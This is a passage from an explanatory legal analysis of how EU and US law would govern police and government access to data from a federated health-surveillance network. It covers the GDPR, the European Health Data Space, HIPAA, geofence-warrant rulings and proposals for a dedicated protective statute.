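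The GDPR gives much less protection against the police. It does not cover national security, and a separate directive governs police use of data in criminal investigations. The GDPR does apply to the body that gives the police the data, but a national law to fight crime can require it to hand the data over. Article 23 also lets national laws restrict people's rights for the same purpose, including the right to learn that police have their data. How well purpose limitation restrains the police therefore depends on each country's laws, such as the German ban that applied in Mainz.

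### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* sets up the European Health Data Space, with common rules for "secondary use", the use of health data for something other than their original purpose. Hospitals, disease registries and makers of wellness apps will have to make data available. Anyone who wants the data must apply to a health data access body, a national office that can grant permits only for listed purposes. These include research, official statistics and public health surveillance, and only public bodies can apply for the last two.

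Permit holders will work in a secure environment that logs what they do, and can take out only anonymous results, much as researchers do in OpenSAFELY. The access body must publish every application, and its decision within 30 working days. Permits can last ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more.

The regulation forbids permit holders to use the data for decisions that harm a person or a group. Because the ban covers groups, it would stop a ministry from using fever counts obtained with a permit to act against a district. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

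The regulation does not cover police work. Detectives can't get a permit, because investigating crime is not a listed purpose, but they can still serve an ordinary order on the hospital or the app's maker. The regulation also leaves in place national laws that give public bodies access to health data for their official tasks, so a ministry covered by such a law would not need a permit.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason. But a country may let public health bodies use the data of people who have opted out, if those bodies cannot get equivalent data another way in time. Surveillance is one of the purposes that qualify, so Paul's opt-out might not keep his flu test out of the network. His opt-out would also not affect permits that the access body had already granted.

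None of these secondary-use rules apply yet. The regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but its chapter on secondary use applies from March 2029, and from 2031 for genetic data and a few other categories. Data from wellness apps are covered from 2029, although countries may set stricter rules for them.

It is unclear how much the regulation would affect readings that never leave a phone. Private individuals have no duty to supply data, so nobody could require Paul to upload his readings. But the duty extends to companies whose control over a product's design lets them supply anonymous data, and these might include the maker of an app that can produce district totals.

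### When a result is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning data about someone who is identified or identifiable. Paul's readings are personal data while they are on his phone. A coordinator that writes a task and sends it to his phone is probably responsible for the calculation there, even though it never receives the readings. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door. It ruled that the community shared responsibility for the notes because it organised and encouraged the preaching, whether or not it could read them.

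An unprotected model update may reveal Paul's temperature and heart rate, so it is personal data if the coordinator can link it to him, for example through his internet address. Split answers are harder to classify. In September 2025, in a dispute involving the EU's bank-resolution authority, the court ruled that coded data can be personal for the body that can decode them but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. By that reasoning, a helper with one half of Paul's answer holds no personal data, while a health authority that can obtain both halves does. Both the legal and the cryptographic protection therefore depend on the two servers being independent.

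A trained model may not be anonymous, although a total for 40,000 people with noise added normally is. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

Once a result is anonymous, purpose limitation no longer applies, and the GDPR does not restrict what police or ministries do with district totals.

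### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for one organisation just because another organisation could identify the person. A second would have let the Commission set rules on when coded data stop being personal. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not".

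The member states' governments agreed with them. They settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), keeping the existing definition and adding standards for coding data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A version of the Commission's idea survives in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but does not bind. Under the recital, organisations should consider their actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities when judging whether they can identify someone, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The European Parliament had not agreed its own position by late October, and negotiations can't start until it does.

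The law on this point has therefore not changed. The Commission's version would have made little difference to split answers, because the court's 2025 ruling already leads to much the same result. It might have mattered more for hospitals, because a coordinator that received a hospital's updates without patients' names could more easily have claimed that it held no personal data.

The governments' position on artificial intelligence could affect the network more. White reports that it would allow AI models to be trained on sensitive data, with new safeguards. In *AI*, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb calls the changes "massive loopholes". If they become law, a coordinator might be able to train a shared flu model without asking participants for consent.

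### The American health-privacy rule

The HIPAA Privacy Rule binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, the clearing houses that process their bills, and their contractors. *§ 164.512*, in the eCFR (the official online text of federal regulations), lists the situations in which they may disclose records without the patient's permission.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital give identifiable records to an agency that the law authorises to collect them for disease surveillance. HHS's *Public Health* explains that such agencies need the records to do their work. The network's hospital servers could therefore lawfully send the agency a list of named patients with flu, and sending only counts would be the designers' choice. Once the agency has the records, the rule mostly stops applying, because it usually does not bind an agency that neither treats nor insures people.

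Another exception covers law enforcement. A hospital may comply with a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena. It may also answer an administrative request, which needs no judge, if the law requires a response, the information is relevant to a legitimate inquiry, the request is specific, and anonymous data would not be a reasonable substitute. Without any legal order, a hospital may still give police a few details to help identify or locate a suspect, a fugitive, an important witness or a missing person. These include name, address, date of birth, blood type, type of injury, and date and time of treatment. The rule permits these disclosures but does not itself require them, so a hospital can insist on an order. In the Medicaid litigation, the law enforcement exceptions were one reason the rule did not protect patients.

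A company that sells watches directly to consumers is usually outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission can sue it for breaking its privacy promises, and requires many health apps to tell users about data breaches. Federal protection for a person's temperature reading therefore depends on whether a nurse or a watch took it. Some states do more; for example, Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 generally requires consent before a company shares health data.

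### Every feverish phone in the district

Suppose a man who is sweating and shivering robs a pharmacy one night. The detectives have no suspect, so they ask the network's coordinator to identify every device in the district that recorded a fever that night.

If the coordinator splits answers between two independent servers, it has a noisy total for the week and no list to hand over. This is true under both legal systems, because an order to produce existing data doesn't apply to data that nobody holds. The GDPR also does not require an organisation to collect identifying details just to comply with it.

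The outcome is less certain if the coordinator skipped safeguards and stored each phone's nightly answer with a device number. The list might include several hundred people, nearly all of them merely ill.

In an EU country, the detectives would need a national law that allows the order and meets the GDPR's conditions for health data. The police directive also lets them process health data only where strictly necessary. A coordinator would have a good argument that exposing hundreds of sick people to find one robber is disproportionate, and a court might well agree. But this protection depends on someone objecting, which the health office in Mainz did not do.

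In the United States, the rules depend largely on who the coordinator is. If it is a hospital group, the HIPAA exceptions apply. The exception for requests without a legal order probably does not cover the detectives' request, because fever is not among the details it lists, and a list of names chosen by fever would reveal who had one. The detectives would need an order, and if they used an administrative request, they would have to show that it was specific.

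If the coordinator is a technology company, the nearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

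On 29 June 2026 the court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that constitutional protection does not depend on how much police learn and that people do not give it up by using ordinary phone services. The government would probably make the same arguments about one night's temperatures from volunteers. The ruling concerns location, so it does not automatically cover body temperature. But a request for one district's readings would also reveal roughly where people live or were, and a health reading is at least as private as a location.

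A search can still be lawful with a valid warrant. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible. Justice Jackson would have ruled this warrant unconstitutional because no judge supervised the narrowing from 19 people to three. A warrant for a whole district would be harder to defend. Even so, courts can admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a defective warrant, so the first robber police caught this way might still go to prison.

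Geofence warrants demand data on everyone near a place. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This is strong evidence that keeping data on devices can defeat them. The change took effect a year before the Supreme Court ruled, and its protection does not depend on a judge's view of any particular warrant.

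*Chatrie* may not help if the coordinator is a federal agency, because the case concerned police obtaining data from a company. One department can get records from another without a magistrate's approval, as happened in the Medicaid transfers.

### Ordering the coordinator to write a task

Detectives who learn that there is no list might ask the coordinator to create one. The coordinator could send every phone in the district a task that returns the owner's identity if the phone recorded a fever on Thursday. If the phone software accepted only anonymous tasks, its maker would also have to change it.

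No known ruling concerns a federated network, and the closest American cases are about phones and cars. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the FBI needed its help.

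In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected that the work would take six to ten staff two to four weeks and would endanger other customers. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the government withdrew its request before any higher court ruled. Also in February, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a drug dealer's phone, reasoning that Congress had considered such a power and not granted it.

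Apple's burden argument would be weaker for a health network, whose coordinator writes new tasks all the time and might finish this one in an afternoon. Apple's argument about other customers would be much stronger. The FBI had a warrant to search the one phone it wanted to open, but the fever task would search thousands of phones, and *Chatrie* suggests that each owner has a claim to constitutional protection.

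In *Company v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court considered another kind of compelled help, the FBI's use of a car's built-in emergency system to listen to the people inside. The court ruled against the FBI because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. This reasoning would not protect a health network, since an extra task could run without disturbing the flu counts.

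Other countries have written the power into statute. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the attorney-general require a technology provider to build a new capability, but not one that creates a "systemic weakness". The Act's definition of that term allows a weakness aimed at a particular person's device. A task for Paul's phone alone might therefore be lawful if police also had the necessary warrant, while a task for a whole district probably would not be. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also lets the government issue notices that require companies to maintain technical capabilities, and forbids the companies to reveal the notices without permission. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after press reports that it had received such a notice. If a coordinator received a secret notice, participants could find out only by examining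 the software.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction includes every EU country, held that a Russian law requiring the messaging service Telegram to decrypt messages was disproportionate, because complying would have weakened encryption for all users. An order to disable the network's secure aggregation for everyone would be open to the same objection. That objection might not apply to an order to add one extra task, since the encryption would still work.

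If the coordinator is a public agency, the minister may already have the power to direct it, as England's health secretary can direct NHS England, and so might not need to compel anyone. In the EU, the directed task would still need a legal basis and have to be proportionate, but a participant would have to know about the task to challenge it on those grounds.

### What a dedicated statute would need

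A law for the network should start with a general ban on using its data for anything but health surveillance, and the ban should override police powers and every other statute, as Australia's COVIDSafe law did. Singapore's approach, which let police use contact-tracing data to investigate seven categories of serious offence, would be a weaker alternative. In the United States, only Congress could enact such a ban, and it would have to override the immigration provision that gave the government access to Medicaid data. The law should also forbid officials to weigh the ban against the seriousness of a crime, because German prosecutors did so even though the ban they faced had no exceptions.

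The ban should cover readings on the phone, answers, model updates and any register of participants. It should also cover district totals, which Singapore and Western Australia left out, at least by prohibiting their use against the people who live there. Requiring anyone to join or to show a result should be an offence, just as COVIDSafe's law made it a crime to require people to use the app.

The tracing laws did not need detailed rules on new tasks because each system did one job. The network's statute should bar anyone from ordering the coordinator or the software's maker to write, sign or send a task for another purpose, or to reduce the noise, and it should state that general laws on technical assistance do not apply. It should fix each person's yearly privacy budget, so that a coordinator who wanted more precise figures would have to ask parliament. Every task's code should be public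 before any phone runs it, and an independent body should approve new kinds of task. Approval would take time in an epidemic, so the body could approve categories in advance, such as questions about symptoms, and review each task within a day or two.

The coordinator should be a health body, and the second server should belong to an organisation that the government cannot direct. Misuse should be a crime, as in Singapore and Western Australia, and the penalties should apply to both the official who requests the data and the one who supplies them. Courts should exclude evidence obtained through misuse, as Western Australia's law requires. A regulator should audit the network and publish the number of requests and refusals every six months, including any from intelligence agencies.

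The network is meant to last, so a single end date would not suit it. The law could lapse every two or three years unless parliament votes to renew it, with no automatic extensions like the ones that kept Israel's phone tracking going. If it lapses, the coordinator should delete its data and the software's maker should remove the function from people's phones. The duty to delete should override archive laws, under which police kept Western Australia's border records, and should extend to copies in police files, which Singapore's law did not cover.
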